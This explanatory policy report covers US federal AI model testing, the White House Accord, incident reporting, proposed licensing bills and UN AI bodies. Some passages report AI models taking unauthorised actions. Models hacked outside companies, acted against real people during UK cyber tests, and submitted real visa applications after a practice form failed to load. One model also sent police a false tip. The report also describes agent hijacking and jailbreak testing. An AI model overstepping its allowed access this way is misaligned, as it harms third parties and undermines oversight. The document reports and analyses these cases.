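The department then removed the announcement from its website. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*, citing Reuters, reports that the link led to an error page by the following Monday. Transformer reports that the department gave no explanation. The deletion left the public with less information about the agreements, but it does not show that they ended. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes tests of what the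 company's models can do, as well as joint work with NIST on testing methods.

CAISI also has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, to support AI evaluation during procurement. This could give CAISI's results more weight, because an agency can decline to buy a model that does badly.

### A published test

CAISI's tests of unreleased American models are not public, so its reports on Chinese models are the best guide to its methods. One of these, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), covers an open-weight model that Z.ai released on 16 June 2026.

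The testers first measured what GLM-5.2 could do by giving it and other models sets of tasks and combining each model's results into a single score. A model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a task. For example, if one model solves half the tasks (odds of 1 to 1), a model 400 points ahead solves about 91% (odds of 10 to 1).

CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Its overall ability was similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. On cyber tasks, it was close to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was only four months older.

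CAISI then tested GLM-5.2's safeguards against jailbreaks and agent hijacking. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email, so that the agent carries them out. GLM-5.2 appeared potentially more resistant to both than other Chinese open-weight models that CAISI had tested. But NIST (2026) warns that people who run an open-weight model on their own machines can get around its safeguards, however well the model resists jailbreaks.

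In July, CAISI and UK AISI jointly tested the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They used ExploitBench, which OpenAI had also run on GPT-5.6. The benchmark measures partial progress, which is more informative than a pass or fail because a model that completes most of the steps could still save a human attacker a lot of work. NIST reports that Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2. UK AISI reports that it trailed the leading American models.

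CAISI finished its report on GLM-5.2 three weeks after the model became publicly available to download, so it could warn users but could not affect the release. Testing an American model before release gives CAISI a chance to get problems fixed, but outsiders cannot see whether it succeeds. According to Transformer, Anthropic's report on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 both list weaknesses that the British institute found, but none from CAISI. CAISI may have found some that the companies left out.

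### How the work divides between CAISI and the NSA

CAISI tests models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. The NSA's classified benchmark under Executive Order 14409 measures only cyber ability, so the two agencies' work overlaps in cyber testing.

Some officials thought the order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The National CIO Review's *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment* notes that CAISI was also missing from the list of agencies taking part in GOLD EAGLE, the White House clearinghouse for software flaws.

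Involving the NSA makes sense because it knows how foreign governments attack computer systems and can use secret information that CAISI could not put in an unclassified test. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, praised the NSA's expertise in a letter to Cairncross and Kratsios but asked them to let CAISI continue its own work alongside the NSA. He argued that CAISI's published research helps companies and outside researchers improve their own tests.

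The NSA also breaks into foreign computers to collect intelligence, so it may sometimes want to keep secret a flaw that a model has found. Outsiders could not tell if this affected its tests. The Brennan Center, a policy institute, is concerned about CISA, the cybersecurity agency that shares responsibility for the classified process, because the administration has cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials.

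### The halt to public reports

In June 2026, a week after Trump signed the order, the Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order. The Journal linked the instruction to worries that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. A detailed report can help attackers by showing which model is best at a dangerous task or which safeguards are weak.

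The halt in publishing was narrower, or shorter, than some accounts suggest. NIST's list of CAISI's publications includes the July reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 and a later item on GLM-5.3, although the Associated Press wrote in November that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". CAISI has also published guidance on handling incidents during AI training and testing, and it is taking comments until February 2027 on a draft on measuring how much AI helps people carry out harmful tasks.

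All the model evaluations on that list since the halt are of Chinese models, though CAISI had rarely published evaluations of American models before the halt either. The list includes a joint test with the British institute before a model's release in late 2024, and every later evaluation of a named model is of a Chinese one. The halt may therefore have taken away little that the public had been getting, but it made future reports on American models less likely.

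CAISI's reports on Chinese models have also become narrower. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, complained to Lutnick in August that recent reports no longer covered propaganda and censorship. Trump's AI Action Plan had required CAISI to study both and to publish its findings "as appropriate". Results on censorship seem unlikely to help a hacker, so the security argument does not explain this omission.

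### A centre without a permanent head

The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as head of CAISI in April 2026 after four days in the job. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. The Commerce Department replaced him with Chris Fall, whose "scientific leadership" a spokesman praised in The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026).

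Fall resigned in July. A Commerce official told Axios that his appointment had always been temporary, while Khanna cited reports that the White House had pushed him out. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. The department said it expected to name a successor within weeks, but it had not done so by early November.

A temporary head can run tests but is less able to resist pressure over the results. Burns's removal is stronger evidence of political control, because it shows that the White House could decide who led CAISI before any change in its reporting lines.

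### Which White House office do staff report to?

On 8 November 2026, the Associated Press reported, citing two former government officials, that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to an unspecified "office of the White House".

The most specific evidence is the October plan for three senior CAISI officials to report to both Kratsios at OSTP and Cairncross at ONCD. Reuters attributed its account of the plan to The Information. The Associated Press may have been describing the same arrangement or a looser one that covered more staff. Neither report is evidence that CAISI answers only to OSTP. ONCD probably has at least as much influence over CAISI as OSTP does, given Cairncross's part in the June halt.

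In defense of the change, an official told The Information that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department showed the need to bring CAISI's leaders closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI. In June, Lutnick and the White House offices wanted different things from OpenAI. CAISI had tested Anthropic's models days before Lutnick's order, but Transformer concludes that CAISI's findings seem to have had little influence on what followed. Testers who report directly to senior officials would have a better chance of being heard. Supporters also told the Associated Press that being closer to Trump could bring CAISI more money.

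Critics fear that the White House could change or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told the Associated Press that she wanted "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" in such institutions. CAISI's results on American models are mostly secret, so if an official softened a result before it reached the president or the company, nobody outside could compare the two versions.

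The critics' case is weaker if they assume that CAISI was independent before. It has always answered to the Commerce Secretary, a political appointee whose department exists to promote economic growth, although the Associated Press calls it "an independent division". Jade Leung, the chief technology officer of Britain's institute, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, yet the institute still publishes weaknesses in leading American models. CAISI's freedom to publish results that officials dislike may therefore matter more than which office its staff report to.

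Congress could protect CAISI by writing its role into law. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, argues for this in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*. It also calls for more money and protection "against political turnover". Conservatives and critics of the administration thus partly agree on the remedy. A law could set CAISI's duties and require it to publish, but the president would still have much influence over who ran it.

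### The request to keep models from British testers

In September 2026, ONCD asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. Politico first reported the request on 24 September, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior US official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners, and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model".

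That could be true of GPT-5.6, which US officials saw early. But the British institute tested the model in time for OpenAI to act on its findings before the public launch.

Anthropic appears to have complied so far. It did not give the institute Mythos 5.1, an update to the model in the June dispute. It announced that only "a set of U.S. organizations" could use the update, and said it was working with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners as quickly as possible. Neither company commented on the request.

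The British response was restrained. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it did not have access to Mythos 5.1. Britain has little leverage over the companies because they give the institute access voluntarily.

The American argument has some force. A model that finds flaws in American systems could be dangerous in foreign hands, and a short delay gives agencies time to fix those flaws. Testing itself can also cause harm. In August, the British institute disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations during its cyber tests, and it changed its procedures, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026). However, the US official's stated reasons concerned the security of American systems, not the safety of British testing.

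The harm done by the request depends on how long the American review takes. A review of a few days would do little. If it lasts until just before launch, the British institute will have to rush its tests or do them after the public has the model. Developers could then lose the help of the government testers with the best public record of finding weaknesses in their safeguards.

### Should someone outside government do the testing?

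Private evaluators already test many models, but the developer usually chooses and pays them, which gives evaluators who want to be hired again a reason to be lenient. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse between developers and evaluators to avoid this problem. Nicholas Garcia and Siegel Singh wrote the paper, and Singh also criticised CAISI's closer ties to the White House.

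The clearinghouse would accredit evaluators against minimum standards, collect fees from companies that chose to take part, and assign an evaluator to each audit. In the invented example, Larch would pay into the scheme but could not choose the firm that examined Heron. Garcia and Siegel Singh prefer this to relying on a government agency alone because they think recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent of politics.

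That reasoning also raises doubts about their proposed clearinghouse. It would be a federal body, so a president who could put pressure on CAISI might also influence which firms the clearinghouse accredited. The arrangement could still be harder to control than a single testing centre if several firms did the testing and could publish their results.

The voluntary fee is another weakness, because a developer that expected a bad result could choose not to take part. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would address this by requiring frontier companies to have a licensed auditor. CAISI would license and oversee the auditors, and would move out of NIST but stay within the Commerce Department. According to Transformer, however, companies would not have to follow an auditor's recommendations.

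Private evaluators also cannot fully replace government testers. Judging whether a model helps someone build a nuclear weapon may require classified knowledge. Each additional firm with access to an unreleased model increases the risk that someone could steal it, and the accident in Britain happened at one of the best-funded testers in the world. A mixed system would reduce these risks. Private firms would check most safeguards, and government staff with security clearances would run the tests that depend on secrets. Someone would still need the power to act on a bad result, and neither CAISI nor the proposed auditors would have that power.

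## What has Washington proposed beyond testing by the government?

The White House has asked frontier developers to police themselves and to let outside auditors check how well they do it. Some members of Congress want to go further and give the government power to block a dangerous model.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a one-page document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that the name uses Trump's preferred term for AI. Jensen Huang signed for Nvidia, Elon Musk for xAI, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Sundar Pichai for Google and Dario Amodei for Anthropic. Amazon and Microsoft, which had joined the voluntary commitments of 2023, did not sign.

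The administration was under pressure to respond because OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% said it would be good to slow AI development, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

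Each company agreed to put four "layers of controls and audits" in place. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets them out:

- Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and should ensure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
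- An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal team and the auditors.

The auditor checks whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", which is a narrower question than whether a model is safe to release. Suppose Larch, the invented developer, accepts monitoring that misses one hacking attempt in twenty. If the monitoring performs as designed, Larch could pass its audit, even if one missed attempt would be a disaster. None of the four layers requires a company to delay a release, publish an audit or send it to the government.

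The 2023 commitments dealt more directly with release because they included red teaming of new models, but most applied only to models more powerful than any already released, according to the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The Accord has no such limit. It also covers training, when some of the recent accidents happened, and gives company boards a formal role.

The Accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, but they set no date. Basu (2026) writes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei told reporters the pact was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

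### The deadlines and the task force

The Accord had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some on 3 December at a meeting with the administration's AI task force. By 31 December 2026, each is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. Stan reports that the companies will also "aim" to hold a meeting of the independent board committee by then. The December list names SpaceX in place of xAI, which Musk also runs.

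The January standards are internal to each company, so the six companies could adopt different minimums. However, the signatories agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices, which could bring the minimums closer together. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor describing the Accord as "nonbinding", and the new dates did not change that. A company that hires nobody by December 31 would therefore not be breaking the law, though it would have broken a public promise.

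Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering; Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office; and Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. One of the task force's aims is to prevent "overregulation", according to *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

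OSTP has a smaller role. Its director, Michael Kratsios, attended the December meeting but is not one of the task force's four leaders. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross has a more definite role because he and Clayton run the working group on the Accord, Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

Kratsios may have more influence through a report on AI risk, which the task force commissioned from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. He co-chairs this panel of outside experts under an executive order of January 2025. The report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability", according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The task force's charter, adopted on 15 October, gives it until about 12 February 2027 to say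 how the government should handle AI.

### Must companies report incidents to the White House?

In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website, one in May and the rest in August. Anthropic had given the model a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found and used the real one, according to Hoefer (2026) in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. The department processed none of the applications and said nobody had compromised its systems. Philadelphia police also said an Anthropic model had sent them a false tip about a murder.

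On 9 October, the task force's leaders responded in a statement to Axios that companies across the AI industry "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. They called the process "a critical national security obligation" that "is not optional". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) described this as a departure from an approach that had been voluntary "at least in name".

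The leaders cited no law that creates this obligation, and no federal statute is publicly known to do so. Their statement mentions a memorandum of understanding with the frontier laboratories, apparently meaning the Accord. But the Accord is voluntary, and none of its four layers requires a company to notify the government. Only six companies signed it, while the demand applies to all AI companies.

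Biden had faced the same problem when he wanted developers to report their test results, and he relied on the Defense Production Act. The task force did not invoke that act, and its leaders did not say what would happen to a company that failed to report, what counts as an incident or how soon "immediately" is. Anthropic had discovered the incidents in late September and contacted the State Department on 8 October, and it is unclear from the statement whether that was fast enough.

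The government's later actions also suggest that the duty is not a legal one. At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the task force put Michael in charge of designing a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. According to a White House account cited by Stan, the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting. The next day, NIST, the NSA and CISA published practices for handling incidents and described them as voluntary.

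A company would still take a risk by ignoring the demand, because Ferguson's FTC has its own legal power over deceptive business practices and the Commerce Department showed in June how quickly it could act against a developer. But neither agency's power creates a general duty to report.

The clearest reporting duties come from state laws in California and New York, which require covered developers to report serious incidents within a fixed time. Even these laws do not specify what investigation should follow or what evidence a company must keep, according to *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026). The developer may therefore control most of the records that could explain an accident.

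Threats may not be the best way to get honest reports, because the people who know about an accident are often those who would be blamed for it. The software company Emergent reports in *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* that the task force has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents. If so, the White House is combining its warning with an incentive. Congress could make that incentive more dependable by writing it into law, since agencies can change their enforcement policies.

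### Can a worried company simply stop?

In September, before the Accord, Amodei called for the industry to slow down frontier AI development. Kratsios argued that companies afraid of their own models can stop by themselves.

Kratsios is right that no law compels Anthropic to train or release a model. A company that sells a product it calls dangerous also invites suspicion that it wants the government to hold back its competitors.

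But Amodei was asking for something a single company cannot bring about. If Anthropic stopped alone, it would lose customers and researchers to rivals, and safety would improve only slightly because those rivals could build an equally dangerous model a few months later. Anthropic could reasonably support a rule for everyone while refusing to stop first, much as a fishing company may support a catch limit but keep fishing until there is one.

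Kratsios may not want a general slowdown. When Trump signed Executive Order 14409 in June, Kratsios wrote that it "is a blessing that these capabilities are being developed by American industry" rather than by adversaries, according to SOFX's *Trump signs AI order putting NSA at center of pre-release model testing*. On that view, the country is safer if American companies stay ahead.

Trump did not take up Amodei's proposal either, and the Accord contains no promise to slow down. On the day of the Accord, he vowed not to "stifle" a technology he expects to surpass the Industrial Revolution, and he praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing".

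### The bills in Congress

Some developers had been asking for federal rules for months. According to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI published its own plan for a federal framework in June, the same week that its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders and that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released their draft Great American AI Act.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three stronger proposals that members of Congress had put forward by early December: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, which has one Republican backer. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, but none has become law.

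Anthropic has been circulating its own AI safety bill. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

| Proposal | How the government could stop a model | Evaluators | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The regulator could block a dangerous model; no binding federal safety standards | Evaluations under the new regulator | Stronger state laws survive |
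| MONITOR Act | An advanced model would need approval before release | Evaluations under the new regulator | Stronger state laws survive |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | The regulator could block a dangerous model and limit how fast capabilities grow | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Stronger state laws survive |
| Anthropic's bill | The government would have to show a court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk | Evaluators would need no licence | Some state laws would give way |

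These proposals differ most in what happens if officials do not act. Under the MONITOR Act, a developer would have to wait for officials' approval, whereas under a power to block, it could go ahead unless they blocked it. Anthropic's bill would make stopping a model harder still, because officials would also have to persuade a judge.

In the earlier example of Larch's model Heron, officials discover on 24 February that it can break into a power company's network without help, and Larch plans to release it to the public on 29 March. If the MONITOR Act covered Heron, Larch could not release it until the regulator approved it, so officials would not have to ask Larch to wait. Under the FRONTIER Act, the regulator would have to decide within about a month that Heron was dangerous enough to block, and would have no binding federal safety standard to measure it against.

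Anthropic's bill would require officials to prove in the same month that a catastrophe was imminent. That could be very hard, since testing a model's abilities doesn't reveal when someone will use them. Under the SAFE AI draft, evaluators working inside Larch might have found the problem in January, while Larch still had time to fix it.

The SAFE AI draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If Heron broke into a hospital's computers during a test, the hospital could seek compensation from Larch without waiting for a regulator to act. Larch would therefore have a reason to be careful during internal deployment, before a rule about release applies. Liability is less useful against the worst disasters, because the damage could far exceed what a company could pay. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months, by which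 time developers may have released several more generations of models.

Anthropic said it would rewrite its bill's wording on state law, which it called "not precise enough." A single federal rule would be simpler for companies to follow, but if Congress overrode the state laws with a weaker rule, the public could have less protection than it has now.

### The argument for compulsory approval

Supporters of a licence for frontier models can make their case in five steps:

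1. Some frontier models could cause severe harm that nobody can undo after release.
2. Developers will sometimes release such a model anyway.
3. Government reviewers can recognise a dangerous model beforehand.
4. The delay costs less than the harm it prevents, even if foreign developers do not wait.
5. Officials will use the power for safety and not for other purposes.

Developers largely accept that the danger is real. In a leaked prospectus for investors, Anthropic warns that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", Basu notes. Whether a release can be reversed depends on the model. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 within hours of receiving the Commerce Department's order, so a power to withdraw closed models can limit some kinds of damage, though it cannot undo a cyberattack or take back instructions for a weapon.

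The case for a licence is strongest for open-weight models, which nobody can recall once they are released and which the White House left out of its voluntary framework. A licence for release would not have covered Anthropic's visa applications, because the model involved was still in testing.

Kratsios's remark directly challenges the second step. Companies have sometimes held a model back on their own, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April. But the New York Times reported on the day of the Accord that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Altman said around the same time that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", which suggests he expects shareholders to make such decisions harder. Voluntary restraint seems to work some of the time, but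 that is not often enough if a single release could be catastrophic.

Government expertise is a more serious difficulty. OpenAI argues in *A blueprint for a federal framework* that the federal government has capabilities no company can match, including classified intelligence, knowledge of defence against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and secure computing. The NSA and the national laboratories have much of this expertise. CAISI, the obvious place for a licensing office, might struggle to review every major model on time with its current budget.

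Reviewers would also need a standard, which is harder to provide than staff. Requiring unbreakable safeguards would probably have kept every frontier model off the market, including GPT-5.6, whose safeguards British testers repeatedly broke, but requiring "reasonable" ones would let officials decide each case as they liked. The third step holds fairly well for a specific, measurable ability, such as completing a cyberattack without human help, but much less well for a general judgment that a model is safe.

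Delay can do harm by keeping a model from cyber defenders, as OpenAI argued in June. The length of the delay matters more than the principle. The 13-day preview of GPT-5.6 did not obviously do much harm, but a review of several months could. A statutory deadline would limit this harm, but Congress would have to decide what happens when the regulator misses it. If models are then approved automatically, an overworked regulator will let some dangerous ones through. If they stay blocked, companies will have to wait because the regulator lacks staff.

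The objection about competition with China is that an American licence would not stop Chinese companies from publishing their models' parameters. CAISI found a four-month gap on cyber tasks between the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and a comparable Anthropic model. If that gap is typical, blocking an American model would delay public access to its abilities by a few months. The delay would still be useful if software makers used the time to repair the flaws the model had found.

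The objection about China also assumes that a licence slows American research. A rule that applies only to release would let developers keep training new models and using them inside the company, though they would lose some revenue and feedback from customers. The objection has more force against the SAFE AI draft, which would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Such a limit could help China catch up unless China accepted one too.

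The risk of political misuse is the hardest objection to a licensing office to answer, because the evidence for it is recent. The White House removed a head of CAISI after four days, and a federal court found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic in a separate dispute. In 2025, people who run or invest in AI companies were among the largest individual donors to MAGA Inc., a committee that supports Trump. OpenAI's Brockman and his wife gave it $25 million, according to The Straits Times. No evidence shows that the money affected any decision about a model, but a licensing office would constantly rule on products made by the president's donors and by companies he dislikes.

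The Commerce Department took two Anthropic models off the market in June without a licensing law, published criteria or a reason in its letter. Opponents of licensing sometimes write as if the government would have no such power without a licensing law. A good statute could constrain officials more by defining the models it covers, requiring written reasons, setting a deadline and letting a company appeal quickly to a court.

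Anthropic's bill offers the most protection against abuse because a judge would have to agree before the government could block a model. Given what happened in June, Anthropic has an obvious interest in this. But the requirement could also keep officials from stopping a dangerous model in time. Congress could instead let the regulator block a model for a few weeks on its own authority and require court approval for anything longer. This would be weaker than the MONITOR Act, but it would not depend on a small agency clearing every advanced model before anyone could use it.

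## What have United Nations bodies proposed for frontier AI?

UN bodies have encouraged governments to promote testing AI systems before deployment. In July 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres also asked companies to test whether AI is safe for children before offering it to them. These requests are not binding. There is no public record of a UN body asking a developer to delay or change a named model, as US officials did with GPT-5.6 and Fable 5.

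Most UN texts on AI deal with broader subjects, such as human rights and poorer countries' access to the technology. This table picks out the parts that bear on release:

| Text | Request that bears on release | Addressed to | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO Recommendation (2021) | Assess a system's effects; test it before sale if it may threaten human rights | Member states and companies | Recommendation |
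| General Assembly resolution 78/265 (2024) | Encourage testing before deployment | Mainly member states | Recommendation |
| *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) | Share standards for evaluating AI | Governments and the UN | Expert advice |
| Global Digital Compact (2024) | Assess effects on human rights throughout a technology's life | Companies | Political commitment by states |
| General Assembly resolution 79/325 (2025) | None | UN bodies | Creates the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue; no duty on developers |
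| Scientific Panel's first report (2026) | None | Governments | Evidence only |
| Secretary-General's Geneva speech (2026) | Agree on baselines for frontier systems; test AI for child safety | States; companies | Appeal |

### UNESCO's impact assessments

UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, produced the earliest of these texts, the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. Its member states adopted the text on 23 November 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared. They had decided in 2019 that it would take "the form of a recommendation" rather than a binding treaty.

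The first policy area in the Recommendation is ethical impact assessment. UNESCO asks governments to set up procedures for identifying how a system could affect human rights, workers and the environment, and for preventing or monitoring the harm. It also asks "AI actors", a term that includes companies, to run broad tests on any system that may threaten human rights before putting it on the market. The tests should take place in real-world conditions if necessary.

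UNESCO clearly asked for testing before release, and OSTP's Blueprint made a similar request a year later. Both requests are weak when applied to general-purpose models, which have no single use to test. UNESCO did not set a level of ability at which a developer should hold a model back.

Members must submit a UNESCO recommendation to their national authorities and report on what they have done, but they can decide to do nothing. UNESCO has been piloting two tools to help them, one that assesses how ready a country is for AI and another that guides an ethical impact assessment. UNESCO designed the impact assessment mainly for officials who buy AI systems, so a developer is most likely to encounter it when selling to a government.

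The United States was not a member of UNESCO in 2021. It rejoined in 2023, but the Trump administration announced in July 2025 that it would leave again at the end of 2026.

### The resolution the United States sponsored

The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution devoted to AI, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (resolution 78/265), without a vote on 21 March 2024, according to the UN's record. SC Media's *UN resolution on AI encourages measures against malicious use* reported that the United States led the drafting and more than 120 other states co-sponsored the resolution.

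The Assembly encouraged states to promote ways to identify, evaluate and test for risks during an AI system's development and before its deployment. It also encouraged ways for users and others to report flaws and incidents after deployment. States were to do this in line with their own priorities, and the resolution covers only non-military AI.

At the time, the Biden administration already required American developers to report their red-team results under Executive Order 14110. The resolution therefore encouraged other governments to take an interest in something the United States had begun to require at home. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The resolution stayed in place, but it had never placed any obligation on the United States.

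According to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations, the resolution calls on states and other "stakeholders", including companies, to "refrain from or cease the use of" AI systems that are impossible to operate in line with human rights law or that pose "undue risks" to people's rights. This is the closest the Assembly has come to prohibiting any civilian AI. However, the Assembly did not name any such system or appoint anyone to decide which systems qualify, so a developer can conclude that its own model is not covered.

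China sponsored another resolution in July 2024, on helping developing countries build their own AI capacity, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote too. For many of its members, getting access to AI is a more pressing problem than restricting its release.

### The advisory body and the Global Digital Compact

Guterres had set up a High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023, with 39 members from governments, companies, universities and civil society. In its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024), the body recommended an international scientific panel and a twice-yearly policy dialogue. Governments could use the dialogue to voluntarily tell each other about AI incidents too serious for their own agencies to handle. It also proposed a standards exchange, which would keep a register of ways to measure and evaluate AI systems.

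The members considered a new international agency for AI but did not recommend creating one yet. They thought states might need an institution with powers to monitor, verify and enforce if the risks became more serious and more concentrated, but they did not specify how serious the risks would have to become. Their report came out 19 months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so they did not have such a model to consider.

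Governments included the panel and the dialogue in the Global Digital Compact, which they adopted at a UN summit on 22 September 2024. The Compact is an annex to a General Assembly resolution, and states' promises in it are political, not legally binding. In it, governments also call on technology companies to examine their effects on human rights throughout a technology's life, including the months before release. But the Compact does not mention tests for dangerous abilities or what a company should do if it finds a problem.

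### What resolution 79/325 created

The Assembly took another 11 months to agree on how the two new bodies would work. On 26 August 2025 it adopted resolution 79/325, again without a vote. Denmark's representative, speaking for the European Union, said the agreement sent "a strong signal to the world" that the UN remained relevant, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Iraq's representative, speaking for a large group of developing countries and China, warned that the group's flexibility did not mean it had given up its priorities, especially help building capacity.

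Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence by "synthesizing and analysing existing research". The terms require it to publish one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year and allow it to add shorter briefs on particular subjects. The Panel has no right to see an unreleased model, and its mandate does not let it tell a government to require a licence.

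The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting where governments, companies, researchers and others compare approaches. Its themes include "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and how to make national rules compatible, according to the United Nations. The Dialogue cannot adopt rules for developers.

The Assembly limited both bodies to non-military AI. The Panel therefore leaves out autonomous weapons and the military misuse of chemistry and biology. That boundary is awkward for frontier models, because a model that can break into a power company's network is useful to both criminals and armies.

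The Panel's 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. They must disclose conflicts of interest, and they elect one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country, according to the Global Solutions Initiative's *How to make the UN’s AI Modalities Resolution count*. Guterres chose his 40 nominees from more than 2,600 candidates, the Inquirer reported. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped develop deep learning, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

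The consensus ended when the Assembly voted on the Panel's members. On 12 February 2026 the United States requested a recorded vote, and the Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2. Paraguay also voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American representative called the Panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

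Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to its Russian member, who it said had close links to state institutions, including a leading bank. Britain's representative urged the Panel's members to agree on procedures for using evidence and handling disagreements, and to publish them.

The Panel went ahead despite the American vote, and two of its members, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, are from the United States, the same number as from China. But most frontier developers are American, and the Panel can only ask for information, so its work would be easier with the US government's support.

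### What the Scientific Panel found about testing

The Panel published its first findings on 1 July 2026, less than five months after the vote. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) is mostly about subjects such as jobs, education, languages and disinformation, but it also includes a critical assessment of testing.

The Panel notes that leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed certain risk thresholds, but that they set those thresholds themselves, with no standard evaluation or outside verification. They also design most of the safety tests. Government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share, so assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". The Panel contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, for which independent assessment is standard.

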